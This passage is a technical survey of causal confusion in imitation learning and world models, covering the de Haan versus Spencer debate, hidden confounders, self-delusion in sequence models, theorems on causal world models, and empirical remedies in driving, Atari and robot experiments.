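Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) agree in *Feedback in Imitation Learning* that policies rely heavily on their previous actions, but they reject the causal explanation. By the standard definition, the state X and the action A are confounded only if p(A | do(X)) differs from p(A | X). They argue that the two are equal in de Haan and colleagues' tasks because the supposed confounder is fully observed.

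The brake light example is consistent with this, because the two probabilities, 0.5 and 0.95, take only the light into account. When the road is also clearly visible, the driver brakes for a pedestrian whether the light is on or off, and setting the light from outside makes no difference. Behavioural cloning would learn this from unlimited data covering every combination of light and road.

Spencer and colleagues attribute the policy's prediction errors to limited data or to a network that cannot represent the expert's policy. A policy that relies on the previous action makes most of its errors at the few steps where the expert changes action. When the policy chooses the actions itself, a mistake becomes part of its next input and leads to another mistake. Spencer and colleagues call this feedback-driven covariate shift. "Covariate shift" means that how often each input occurs changes, but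 the right action for it does not.

They also repeated experiments in which cloning had done badly, including de Haan and colleagues', and report that stronger optimisation and different networks gave reasonable results. The table shows some of their average returns, with standard deviations, for policies cloned from 25 demonstrations.

| Task | Expert | Clone without previous action | Clone with previous action |
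|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | −99.6 ± 10.9 | −107.8 ± 16.4 | −105.4 ± 16.6 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,515 ± 111 | 4,388 ± 495 | 4,338 ± 792 |
| Ant | 4,186 ± 1,081 | 3,353 ± 1,801 | 2,919 ± 1,968 |
| Walker2d | 5,496 ± 89 | 5,349 ± 634 | 4,451 ± 1,491 |

Adding the previous action to the input did not hurt performance on MountainCar, which is good evidence that the failure there was not inevitable. But de Haan and colleagues give no such result for the other four original tasks, Hopper and the Atari games. On Walker2d, returns were about 900 points lower with the previous action, in the direction that causal confusion predicts, but they varied too much to be sure of the effect.

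The two explanations lead to different remedies. De Haan and colleagues remove the misleading input, while Spencer and colleagues keep it and give more weight to recorded states that the clone visits often, which they identify with a simulator and without further help from the expert. If the expert visited all of these states at least occasionally, and the weights are accurate, the bound on the clone's errors grows linearly with episode length instead of quadratically. Spencer and colleagues could not show a benefit on the standard tasks, however, because plain cloning already performed nearly as well as the expert on most of them.

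### The case for a causal explanation

The two sides agree more than they appear to. De Haan and colleagues presented causal confusion as an effect of distribution shift from the start, and both papers describe a policy that relies on a correlation its own actions destroy. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) mention the dispute in passing in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* and regard the problem as a continuing hazard under either name.

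The strength of the objection depends on why a policy fails to detect the real cause. In the brake-light example, the network misread the road 10% of the time. More recordings would not help, because a network that misreads the road still predicts best by following the accurate light. Wen and colleagues likewise apply their condition to settings with plenty of data and no overfitting. If the image shows the pedestrian but the network is too weak to detect them, Spencer and colleagues are right that a better network would solve the problem.

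But the driver may have braked because of a sound, such as another car's horn, and the policy may receive only camera images. Pfrommer and colleagues use this example to distinguish hidden confounders from nuisance variables like the brake light. No network can detect the horn from the image, so the brake light remains the best available clue to what the driver heard. Spencer and colleagues concede that with an unobserved confounder, the policy would perform poorly even with infinite data.

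Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, give an example with a hidden cause but no feedback. An expert must choose between two routes. The sheltered route succeeds 75% of the time, and the exposed route succeeds only if there is no wind. During the demonstrations, there is wind 25% of the time, so the routes are equally good. The expert therefore takes whichever route it is facing, which is the sheltered one two-thirds of the time.

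The learner cannot see which way the expert is facing. It has a compass, but wind sometimes reverses the reading. The compass still predicts the expert's choice fairly well, so a policy trained for accuracy follows it. The table gives the exact success rates during the demonstrations and after the wind becomes more common.

| Policy | Wind 25% of the time | Wind 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.750 | 0.583 |
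| Follows the compass | 0.688 | 0.396 |
| Ignores the compass and matches the expert's route frequencies | 0.750 | 0.583 |

The policy that follows the compass does worst because it takes the exposed route mostly when there is wind. Feedback cannot be the cause, since each episode has only one decision, and neither can missing data, since the demonstrations include every combination of inputs and actions. Tagor and colleagues prove that giving some situations more weight in training does not help, because following the compass is the most accurate prediction for each compass reading, however often that reading occurs.

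This proves that hidden causes and covariate shift are different problems, but not that de Haan and colleagues' policies suffered from a hidden cause. Their nuisance variable was visible, and the shift came from the policy's own actions, whereas here it comes from the weather. Tagor and colleagues also show the reverse in a simulated maze. A cloned policy that used only the appropriate inputs reached 89% of the expert's success rate in a medium maze but 71% in a large one, because its small errors still accumulated.

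Guo and colleagues describe a case that they say no amount of data can fix. An existing robot policy proposes an action, and a small network learns to add a correction from examples in which a human operator took over. They prove that if the network receives the proposed action as an input, learning the correction is equivalent to learning the operator's whole action from scratch, because the network can cancel the proposal and replace it. This explains why such a network may waste the existing policy's skill. But the proof is weak evidence against Spencer and colleagues, because it shows only that the task reduces to ordinary behavioural cloning, which by their argument would succeed with enough data and a complete view of the state.

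Researchers still disagree about how to classify the original experiments. *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) treats causal confusion as a problem of observed nuisance variables, separate from hidden confounders. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) agrees that there is no explicit hidden confounder in the work of de Haan's team or Spencer's, but represents the nuisance correlation as one so that a single theory covers both.

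Two of Spencer's co-authors, Sanjiban Choudhury and J. Andrew Bagnell, later used a causal model themselves. In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022), they and their colleagues consider an expert who knows something the learner must infer from past behaviour. A cloned policy treats its own past actions as if the informed expert had chosen them. If it brakes by chance at the first step, it keeps braking because it treats that action as evidence of a reason to brake. A learner that trains on its own behaviour can avoid this mistake.

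### Experiments that would separate the explanations

DAgger's success doesn't settle whether the problem is covariate shift or a hidden cause, because both explanations predict it. The expert's labels cover the states that the clone actually reaches, which would address covariate shift, and they break the false link between the clone's past actions and the expert's next one, which would address a hidden cause. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (2022), which de Haan co-authored, cites a result that DAgger solves the hidden-cause version.

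Other changes to the training would have different effects under the two explanations:

| Change | If data or the network are the limit | If a cause is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Much more data and a better network, same inputs | The failure should disappear | The failure should remain |
| More weight on states the clone visits | Can help a limited network | Does not help once the network predicts as well as its inputs allow |
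| Adding the information that only the expert had | Nothing to add | The failure should disappear, given enough data |
| Removing the nuisance variable | Should help | Should help |

The published results cover only part of this. De Haan and colleagues increased the amount of data, and on some tasks the confounded policy eventually caught up, as Spencer and colleagues' explanation predicts. On others it did not within the range tested, but the network stayed the same, so its limits could have been responsible. Spencer and colleagues improved the networks and the optimisation, but their table leaves out the four tasks where a result would be most informative. Training larger networks on more demonstrations of Hopper and the three Atari games, with and without the previous action, would show whether limited data and capacity caused those failures.

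## Causal errors inside learned world models

A hidden cause can bias a world model as well as a cloned policy. A model fitted to an expert's recorded behaviour learns p(outcome | action), how often each outcome followed each action when the expert chose the action. Planning requires p(outcome | do(action)), how often the outcome will follow when the planner chooses it. If something missing from the recordings influenced both the expert's choice and the outcome, the two probabilities can differ, and the planner may exploit the difference.

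### A hazard that the model cannot see

The following illustration uses invented numbers. A driver sometimes meets a hazard, such as a pedestrian outside the camera's view. The recordings show when the driver braked and when there was a collision, but not the hazard. A hazard is present 20% of the time. The driver brakes in 90% of hazards and in 5% of other cases. Collisions follow 10% of hazards if the driver brakes and 80% if not, and never occur without a hazard. In 1,000 cases, this gives:

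| Situation | Cases | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard, driver brakes | 180 | 18 |
| Hazard, driver does not brake | 20 | 16 |
| No hazard, driver brakes | 40 | 0 |
| No hazard, driver does not brake | 760 | 0 |

The driver braked in 220 cases, and 18 of them ended in a collision, so the model predicts an 8.2% chance of a collision after braking. Of the 780 cases without braking, 16 (2.1%) ended in a collision. Braking appears dangerous because the driver mostly brakes when there is already danger.

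A planner that uses this model to avoid collisions will never brake, so it will collide in 160 of the 200 hazards, or 16% of all cases. Always braking would cause only 20 collisions, or 2%, compared with 3.4% for the human driver. This is a value inversion, even though the model's predictions match the recordings perfectly.

If the recordings included the hazard, the model could learn the collision rate for each action with and without it, then weight the two rates by how often hazards occur. This calculation, called backdoor adjustment, gives 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0 = 2% for braking and 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0 = 16% for not braking.

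### Why more recordings do not help

More recordings of the same kind make the estimates of 8.2% and 2.1% more precise but don't remove the causal error. Song and Cai (2026) prove more generally, in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, that once the agent chooses the actions, even the best model of the recorded behaviour has a mean squared error of at least the squared gap between its prediction and the true average. For not braking, the gap is 0.16 − 0.021 = 0.139, so the mean squared error is at least 0.019. In a system with several connected parts, the error can also spread from one part to the next and grow, shrink or cancel out.

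Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, gives three conditions under which recordings are enough:

- **Consistency:** an action has the same effect whether the expert chose it or someone else set it.
- **Conditional exchangeability:** given the recorded history, the expert's choice carries no further information about what each action would lead to.
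- **Positivity:** the expert sometimes takes each action in each situation.

The hidden hazard violates exchangeability, but positivity can fail even when nothing is hidden. If the driver always brakes at red lights, a model can ignore the action and predict from the light alone that the car will stop. It may then predict a stop even if the planner accelerates. *AnyGoal* (2026) describes how a world model can degenerate in this way into a predictor of the recorded behaviour.

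Yu also constructs a family of two-action environments in which no learner can do well everywhere from recordings alone, even with unlimited data. The driving example illustrates this if we add a second world with no hazards, where braking itself causes collisions because other cars rear-end the vehicle. If the collision rates there are 8.2% with braking and 2.1% without, the recordings look the same as those from the first world, but the best policy is now never to brake. A learner that has only the recordings must behave the same way in both worlds. Its best compromise is to brake at random about 70% of the time, which in each world causes 4.3 percentage points more collisions than that world's best policy.

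In Yu's family, one informative intervention is enough to identify the best policy. The driving example would need many trials, because most trials end without a collision in either world.

### Uncertainty about which world produced the data

An ensemble does not solve this problem. With enough data, its members all predict 8.2% and 2.1%, so a penalty based on their disagreement disappears. With less data, the penalty may even be smaller for not braking, because the recordings contain more examples of it.

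Pace, Yèche and colleagues (2023), in *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding*, train several models that all reproduce the recorded behaviour, each using its own hidden variable. They call the variance in the models' value estimates "delphic uncertainty" and reduce an action's value in proportion to it.

In the driving example, never braking has collision rates of 2.1% and 16% in the two worlds, while always braking has rates of 8.2% and 2%. Always braking has both the lower average and the smaller disagreement, so the agent would brake.

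The result depends on which worlds the engineer includes. The recordings also fit a world in which the driver refrains from braking whenever braking would cause a crash. Braking in the 780 cases where the driver did not brake could then have caused 780 collisions, which puts the worst possible collision rate for always braking at 79.8%, compared with 23.6% for never braking. An agent that minimized its worst possible collision rate across every world that fits the recordings would therefore never brake. Pace and colleagues use only a limited set of worlds, which they found was enough to improve results in practice.

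They first tested the method on a simulation of sepsis treatment in which the patient's diabetic status was hidden. More data reduced epistemic uncertainty but not delphic uncertainty, which increased with the strength of the hidden influence. They then used records of more than 33,000 intensive-care stays and hid up to 14 patient variables from the learner. With all 14 hidden, their method scored 62.2, compared with 59.6 for behavioural cloning and 59.3 for Conservative Q-Learning, the offline method to which they added the penalty. With none hidden, Conservative Q-Learning scored 68.2 and their method 67.6, a difference within the margin of error.

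These scores are estimates from the records, because no patient received the treatments the policies chose. Pace and colleagues used the 14 variables to correct the estimates, but could not correct for unrecorded influences on the doctors' decisions.

### Data that the agent collects itself

An agent that chooses its own actions avoids this hidden confounding if its world model receives all the information its policy uses. Sutton's online Dyna agents meet this condition because both receive the same state. An agent that cannot observe the hazard will sometimes brake and sometimes not, regardless of whether a hazard is present. Its data will therefore show the true collision rates of 2% and 16%, although it must have some collisions to learn them.

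Adding the agent's data to the expert's recordings may not correct the model at once. If the agent brakes at random half the time and the engineer trains one model on the combined data, the model will continue to favour not braking until the agent's data make up about 30% of the total. Keeping the two sources separate would avoid this delay.

An agent's own data can still mislead it if its policy has access to information that its model lacks. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka et al., 2020) studies models that save computation by predicting only part of what the agent will observe. In the paper's example, an agent can stay at home for a reward of 0.6 or visit a forest, where it is equally likely to meet a teddy bear or a grizzly bear. The reward is 1 for hugging the teddy, −0.5 for hugging the grizzly, and 0 for running away.

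The agent has learned to hug teddies and run from grizzlies, so in its experience, visiting the forest and hugging nearly always earned 1. Its model predicts the reward from the starting state and the planned actions, but doesn't predict which bear the agent will meet. It therefore predicts a reward close to 1 for a plan to visit the forest and hug. But committing to a hug before seeing the bear earns 0.25 on average, and even an agent that looks before it acts earns only 0.5, so the agent should stay at home.

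The remedy is to include the agent's intended action in the model. The agent must also sometimes act at random, so that the data include hugs it did not intend. The model can then learn that a hug earns 1 when the agent intended to hug and −0.5 when it intended to run. Averaging over the two intentions gives the correct value of 0.25 for a hug, and following the intention gives 0.5, so the planner stays at home. Rezende and colleagues trained models on this task and searched them exhaustively for the best plan. With the uncorrected model, the search still chose the forest.

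Another experiment used a simulated 3D maze in which food appeared at random on one of two sides. The corrected model correctly generated food at the end of about half its rollouts, while the uncorrected model generated it too often.

When experiments are impossible, natural variation may be able to replace them. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) uses airline tickets as an example. Holidays raise both fares and sales, so a learner may conclude that higher fares increase sales. Fuel prices affect fares but not people's wish to travel, which makes them an instrumental variable. If a rise in fuel prices adds $20 to a fare and sales then fall by ten seats, each extra dollar reduces sales by about half a seat. The method fails if the instrument also affects sales other than through fares.

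### Agents that treat their own actions as evidence

The same confusion can arise during use, as with the clone that keeps braking after it brakes once by chance. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) analyses this in sequence models, which learn to predict the next item in a recorded sequence of actions and observations. Such a model can serve as both a policy and a world model.

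In an example from Ortega and colleagues, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. The recorded expert knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. A model trained on the recordings lacks this information, so it picks a box at random. It then predicts a prize with certainty, because every box opened in the recordings contained one. The correct probability is one half, since the model's random choice gives no evidence about where the prize is. Ortega and colleagues call this error a self-delusion.

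Their remedy is to treat the agent's actions as interventions. If θ is the hidden fact, a is the action and o is the observation that follows, the two ways of updating beliefs are:

Deluded: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) P(a | θ) P(o | θ, a)

Correct: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) P(o | θ, a)

The correct version omits P(a | θ), the probability that an expert who knew θ would have chosen a. The agent then learns only from the results of its actions.

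They compared the two versions on a choice among five slot-machine arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert chooses the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. If the agent tries arm 3 and wins nothing, the odds that arm 3 is the best, relative to any other arm, should fall to a third of their previous value. But a deluded agent also counts its own choice as evidence, which multiplies the odds by six, so they double despite the loss.

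The deluded agent settled on the best arm in one of three runs, while the corrected agent did so in all three. In one run, the deluded agent chose the same poor arm in 19 of 20 rounds and won only five times. The demonstration is small, but the doubled odds explain the difference.

A related error occurs when an engineer uses a sequence model to find which actions usually precede a high return. In the box problem, the model would recommend either box and predict a certain win.

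Ortega and colleagues regard self-delusion as unrelated to confounding in the observations. But both failures share a mechanism with the hazard example, because in each case the expert's action is evidence about something hidden and the agent's own action is not.

One way to train a network to avoid delusions is to collect expert labels for the situations it reaches, much as DAgger does. This requires an available expert who knows the hidden fact. Training a network to avoid delusions from recordings alone was an open problem in 2021. If the agent departs from a recorded sequence, the recording no longer shows what would happen next, and a similar recording may come from a case with a different hidden fact. Delusions are a negligible problem if the observations soon reveal the hidden fact.

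### What robust and general agents must have learned

An agent that can cope with any change to its environment needs to know what causes what. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove a version of this for an agent that knows how its environment has changed and must act without further training. If the agent chooses optimally after every change in a large set, its choices are enough to reconstruct the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that affect its reward. If its choices are slightly worse than optimal, the errors in the reconstructed probabilities grow in proportion to the shortfall, and the reconstructed graph may lack weak causal links.

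The proof uses the points at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose a hazard causes an average loss of 80 if the agent does not brake and 10 if it does, and braking itself adds a loss of 35. Braking then reduces the expected loss if the chance of a hazard is above 50%. An experimenter creates a hazard with probability q and otherwise does not intervene. If hazards normally occur 20% of the time, an optimal agent will start braking at q = 0.375, because 0.375 + 0.625 × 0.2 = 0.5. Someone who knows the losses and observes the value of q at which the agent starts braking can therefore work out the normal rate of 20%.

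The theorem has demanding assumptions. The agent must handle changes to every relevant variable, including those it cannot observe, and random mixtures of these changes. Its decision must not influence the variables that determine its reward, which excludes most control tasks, though Richens and Everitt expect the result can be extended. Some change in the environment must be able to alter the best decision. The theorem also holds only for "almost all" environments, excluding finely balanced cases such as a variable that affects the reward's variance but not its average.

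They also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to choose well after such changes. Together, the two results imply that if the available data fit several causal models, as the driving recordings do, no training method can guarantee an agent that copes with all these changes. But an agent can still perform well in its original environment without a causal model.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, ask what an agent must know to achieve many different goals in an environment that stays the same. Suppose that for any goal with up to n successive steps, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Its policy then determines each transition probability P with an error of at most

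√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the limit is about 0.11 for 51-step goals and 0.03 for 501-step goals. For a rare transition with P = 0.01, the limit at 51 steps is 0.021, more than twice the transition's probability, so a capable agent may know almost nothing about a rare hazard.

Richens and colleagues recover the transition probabilities by offering the agent pairs of incompatible goals and observing which it pursues. For example, the agent might bet on whether an action will succeed more than k times in n attempts. The value of k at which it changes its bet roughly indicates how often it expects the action to succeed. This method requires goals with several steps. They prove that nothing useful about the transition probabilities can be recovered from an agent that is optimal only for goals it must reach on its next move.

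In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, the recovered model had a low average error even though the agents failed completely at some goals. The error fell as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

This theorem assumes a finite environment with fixed rules, in which every state is reachable from every other and the agent observes the full state, so it does not cover the hidden hazard. It also shows only that the policy contains the information, not that the agent uses it to plan.

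Achieving new goals requires less causal knowledge than coping with changes to the environment. Suppose an engine fault and a warning light always appear in the same time step. An agent can predict both and plan around them without knowing which causes the other. But if a mechanic disconnects the light, the agent needs to know whether the fault will disappear too.

### When an imitator can recover the expert's behaviour

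A cloned policy that cannot observe the hazard can match the driver's overall braking rate of 22%, but it cannot brake at the right moments. It would collide in 12.9% of cases, nearly four times as often as the driver. In Tagor and colleagues' earlier example with two routes, matching the expert's frequencies was enough because the direction the expert faced affected the choice of route but not whether a route succeeded.

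The sequential π-backdoor criterion, which Daniel Kumor and others introduced in 2021, determines from a causal graph whether imitation can succeed. For each action that affects the final outcome, the imitator needs a set of visible variables that accounts for every link between the expert's action and the outcome, apart from the action's own effect. If these sets exist, an imitator that uses only those variables can match the expert's performance. In the driving example, no visible variable accounts for the hazard, so the criterion is not met.

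Checking the criterion over a whole episode is impractical when it lasts 1,000 steps or more. Tagor and colleagues prove that a short window is enough if hidden influences reach back only a limited number of steps and the causal structure is the same at every step. They combined the short window with SQIL and IQ-Learn, two existing imitation methods in which the agent also practises in the environment. SQIL rewards the agent for transitions that match the expert's, while IQ-Learn infers values that would explain the expert's behaviour.

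They tested the methods in simulated mazes. The ant robot had a compass that wind could disturb, as in the two-route example, and a humanoid had a vibration sensor that tremors could disturb. The causal methods ignored these misleading sensors. The table gives percentage success rates after the wind or tremors changed.

| Maze | Expert | Causal cloning | Causal SQIL | Causal IQ-Learn | Best method using the misleading sensor |
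|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium | 87.6 | 77.9 | 90.7 | 84.3 | 0.0 |
| Ant, large | 55.9 | 39.8 | 45.0 | 58.9 | 0.0 |
| Humanoid, medium | 33.8 | 10.4 | 24.7 | 19.1 | 5.4 |
| Humanoid, large | 7.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |

Ignoring the compass clearly helped in the ant mazes. The results from the large humanoid maze provide little evidence, because even the expert rarely succeeded and the differences are within the margin of error. The imitator in the ant mazes also could not see the ant's orientation, so the full criterion did not hold and recovery was not guaranteed. The good results there are evidence that the approximation works on these tasks.

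Tests under the original conditions would not have revealed the problem. When the wind and tremors matched those in the demonstrations, the methods that used the misleading sensors did about as well as the causal ones, and sometimes better.

The causal methods also need a correct causal graph. Tagor and colleagues knew the graph because they had built the environments. For real driving data, an engineer would have to include the hazard in the graph without having seen it in the recordings.

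## Causal confusion in later driving, game and robot experiments

De Haan and colleagues deliberately added the misleading cue to their experiments, and Tagor and colleagues built unreliable sensors into their mazes. Later work on driving, games and robots provides some evidence on whether causal confusion also appears when researchers don't build in its cause, and whether a remedy for one nuisance variable works for others.

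Researchers usually judge a remedy by whether it raises the policy's score. A higher score does not prove that the policy found the true causes, because it may have improved for another reason or switched to a different correlate. A stronger test is to change only the suspected cue. If a remedy has stopped a cloned driver from relying on the brake light, the driver will no longer brake when an experimenter switches the light on by hand.

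### Stopped cars and repeated actions

The best-known case without a planted cue comes from simulated driving. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, Santana and colleagues, 2019) describes the "inertia problem", in which a cloned driver stops the car and never moves again. In recorded driving, a stopped car is nearly always still stopped a moment later. If a driver waits 300 frames at a red light, the rule "a stopped car stays stopped" is wrong in only one of them. A policy that receives the car's speed can learn this rule and, once stopped, keep waiting because its speed is zero.

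Codevilla and colleagues measured how many test drives ended with the car staying put, using four training runs for each setting. The problem became more common as they added training data. This is consistent with the view of Spencer and colleagues, who expect cloning to succeed when the data cover every combination of inputs, because more hours of ordinary driving mostly repeat the same correlation. The count doesn't show why each car stayed put, since a policy that cannot detect the green light would also keep the car stopped.

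*Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) reports that the movement of nearby vehicles can prompt a stuck car's policy to set off. To fix inertia failures, the paper trains the first stage of the network to predict whether the car should move. This prevented most of them, but a few remained at traffic lights.

Wen and colleagues observed that their clones copied earlier actions, and they called this more general version of the problem the "copycat problem". Their remedy uses three networks. An encoder compresses the observations into a short code, a second network predicts the next action from the code, and an adversary is trained to recover the previous action from it. The encoder is trained to make the adversary fail.

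Removing everything about the previous action would also remove useful information, because successive actions are often similar. The adversary therefore also receives the next action, so training rewards the encoder only for removing information about the previous action that the next action doesn't provide. Random noise in the encoder's output further limits how much information it can carry.

The remedy raised the average reward on all six simulated robots. On Hopper, the reward rose from 293 to 1,086, compared with 1,780 for the expert. On Humanoid, it rose only from 565 to 671, far below the expert's 4,963.

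Wen and colleagues also checked whether the shortcut was gone. In a version without the noise, the previous action was no easier to predict from the code than from the next action alone. This is better evidence than the reward that the shortcut was gone, because it measures the information the policy was supposed to lose. On held-out data, the same version's mean squared error in predicting the expert's next action was about ten times the plain clone's (0.0095 against 0.0009), yet it earned more than twice the reward.

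### Hiding objects and following the expert's gaze

In image-based tasks, the misleading cue may be an object on the screen. OREO, which Park, Seo and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, hides whole objects while training the policy. Ordinary dropout hides individual numbers inside a network, so an object that affects many of them remains detectable. OREO first trains a network that assigns the same code to similar parts of an image. During policy training, it picks codes at random and hides every part that has them. The policy therefore cannot depend too heavily on any one object, whether or not that object influenced the expert.

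Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, use information about the expert instead. An eye tracker records where the expert looks, and a program turns this into a map that is brightest around the points of gaze. The map also includes slightly earlier and later glances at reduced strength. Training then minimises

L = L_BC + λL_GP

where L_BC is the usual cloning loss and L_GP is the squared difference between the gaze map and a map of where the policy's image network is most active. The weight λ sets the importance of matching the gaze. The finished policy needs no eye tracker.

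They recorded 1,160 minutes of play on 15 Atari games and trained policies on two versions of each game, one ordinary and one with the previous action displayed on screen. For each method and game, they trained eight models and tested each with 100 random seeds. They also retested OREO and GMD, an older method that uses gaze to guide dropout. The middle columns of the table give the average gain over plain cloning. The last column, calculated from the published scores, gives the average percentage drop in each method's score when the previous action was displayed.

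| Method | Gain in ordinary games | Gain with the cue | Loss caused by the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | – | – | 30% |
| OREO | 13.0% | 11.3% | 31% |
| GMD | 9.6% | 17.9% | 25% |
| GABRIL | 13.0% | 27.1% | 22% |
| GMD and GABRIL together | 22.7% | 32.7% | 23% |

The cue lowered the plain clone's score in all 15 games. OREO improved on cloning, but the cue lowered its score just as much, so its gain in this test probably didn't come from resisting the cue. GABRIL resisted the cue somewhat better, but its score on Demon Attack still fell from 1,123 to 437. Each version of a game had its own trained models, so these losses measure the effect of having the cue available during training, not how a trained policy reacts when the cue changes.

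The gains in the ordinary games show that gaze can help when nobody has planted a cue, but they may not come from preventing causal confusion. Gaze may instead teach the network to notice small but important objects, such as the ball in Breakout.

For a more realistic test, Banayeeanzade and colleagues used the driving simulator CARLA. They chose the ten tasks that seemed most likely to cause confusion and recorded 20 demonstrations of each. GABRIL raised the driving score by 8.2% on familiar routes and 8.5% on unfamiliar ones. The paper's headline figure of 76% compares this gain with the next best method's. The researchers trained only one model per method, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

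Their theoretical argument assumes that the expert's gaze never depends on nuisance variables. They acknowledge that this is not always true, since experts can get distracted.

### A robot that depended on stationary cubes

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, came closer to changing only the suspected cue. They used the Action Chunking Transformer (ACT), a network that turns camera images and joint positions into short sequences of movements. In a simulator, one robot arm had to pick up a red cube and pass it to another arm. Six other cubes lay on the table in every demonstration, always in the same places. For the test, Chen and colleagues removed only those six cubes.

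The proposed remedy, Causal-ACT, applies de Haan and colleagues' reward-based search over masks to the 153,600 numbers that describe the image. Each success rate in the table is an average over three trained models, with 50 attempts per model.

| Method | Six cubes present | Six cubes removed |
|---|---|---|
| ACT | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| Causal-ACT | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| Causal-ACT with a random mask | – | 0.48 |
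| ACT, trained with six cubes of varied colour and position | – | 0.34 |
| ACT, trained with one to six varied cubes | – | 0.91 |

The first row shows that ACT depended on the extra cubes. This may not have been causal confusion, because the cubes never changed, so their positions and colours could not predict what the expert would do next. ACT may have failed only because it had never seen a nearly empty table. A closer test would correlate the cubes' positions with the expert's movements during training, then break the correlation.

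Even a random mask did twice as well as ordinary ACT, so some of Causal-ACT's improvement came from hiding features during training. The search then raised success from 0.48 to 0.82. Because the search selects for reward, running it without the six cubes would mean choosing the mask directly for the test conditions.

Chen and colleagues dispute de Haan and colleagues' view that the search requires each number to represent a separate variable. They prove that the expert's causes determine the action uniquely even when the observed variables influence one another. But the proof does not show that a mask can isolate those causes when each number mixes several of them.

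### The bookshelf task

Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, tested a planted cue on a real robot arm. The robot had to take a book from a shelf. If the book lay alone, the correct movement was a horizontal pull. If another book lay on top, the robot had to pull vertically so that the upper book would not fall. The 120 demonstrations linked the movement to the colour of the background:

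| Situation and movement | White background | Dark background |
|---|---|---|
| Book alone, horizontal pull | 60 | 0 |
| Book on top, vertical pull | 20 | 40 |

Whether there was a book on top predicted the movement perfectly, while a white background went with a horizontal pull only 75% of the time. The policy still often pulled horizontally when there was a book on top and the background was white. In 25 trials with a white background, it succeeded 44% of the time.

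In the earlier brake-light example, by contrast, the cue was a better guide than the network's perception of the road. A cue can evidently mislead a policy even when the true cause is visible and more reliable, perhaps because a network can detect a large white area more easily than a second book.

CUPID looks for the demonstrations responsible for failures:

1. Run the policy 25 times, and score each success as 1 and each failure as −1.
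2. Estimate how much each demonstration contributed to the actions in each run. The estimate uses influence functions, which approximate the effect of giving one demonstration slightly more weight in training, without retraining the policy.
3. Multiply each contribution by the score for that run, and average over the runs.
4. Remove the demonstrations with the lowest averages, and train a new policy on the rest.

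On the bookshelf task, CUPID removed half of the demonstrations, mainly horizontal pulls in front of a white background. Success rose from 44% (11 of 25 trials) to 84% (21 of 25), which is unlikely to be due to chance.

The choice of demonstrations mattered. Demo-SCORE, an earlier method, trains a classifier to distinguish successful runs from failed ones. The classifier associated failure with the book on top, which was present in the failed runs, instead of with the background. Two methods that used measures of demonstration quality barely improved results, because they favoured the more uniform horizontal pulls.

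The trial shows that the selection improved the robot's performance, but it does not show that the new policy ignores the background. Agia and colleagues kept the background white throughout, and a policy that had only become more likely to pull vertically would also have done better with a book on top. Repeating the trials with the same books and a dark background would help distinguish these explanations.

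### A correction that cancels the original action

The training problem itself can supply a shortcut without a planted cue, as in the work of Guo and colleagues on networks that correct an existing robot policy. Suppose the policy proposes moving 5 mm to the right, but a human operator takes over and moves 2 mm to the right instead. The correction network should then output −3 mm. If it receives the proposed action as an input, it can cancel the proposal with −5 mm and add its own estimate of the operator's movement. Cancelling fits every training example exactly, so more data will not make it less likely, and the existing policy's skill goes unused.

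Their remedy is to give the network only the size of the proposed movement, not the proposed action itself. They tested this in a simulation where a robot places a soft pad on a target. The original policy, π0.5, succeeded in 57.5% of trials. Adding the correction network raised this to 95.0%, but success fell to 40.0% when that network was given the proposed action. Judging by the percentages, there appear to have been 40 trials per method, probably ten at each of four target positions.

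The two correction networks differed in only one input, so this is good evidence that the input caused the failure. With so few trials, it's less certain that the network with the shortcut was worse than no correction at all. That network did place the pad more accurately than the original policy, with an average overlap of 50.9% against 39.3%.

Withholding the proposed action may not work if the correction network is large enough. Both networks receive the same camera images, so the correction network might infer the proposed action from them and cancel it again.

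On a real robot inserting plugs into sockets, the correction network raised the success rate from 10.0% to 53.3%, with 30 trials per method. Retraining the original policy on two hours of human corrections, which took the same amount of human work, gave a success rate of 20.0%. These trials did not include a version with the shortcut.

### Robots that follow the scene and ignore the instruction

Vision-language-action models receive camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl in the drawer". If every training scene with a bowl and an open drawer has the same instruction, the image alone predicts the correct movement. The model can then ignore the instruction without increasing its training error.

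Guo and colleagues cite two 2025 studies that found signs of this. Xing and others found that general-purpose robot policies associated actions with camera viewpoints and ignored the instruction. *LIBERO-Plus* found that such policies were largely insensitive to changes in the instruction's wording. A 2026 paper on the CofactVLA method attributes this to the imbalance between a detailed image and a short sentence.

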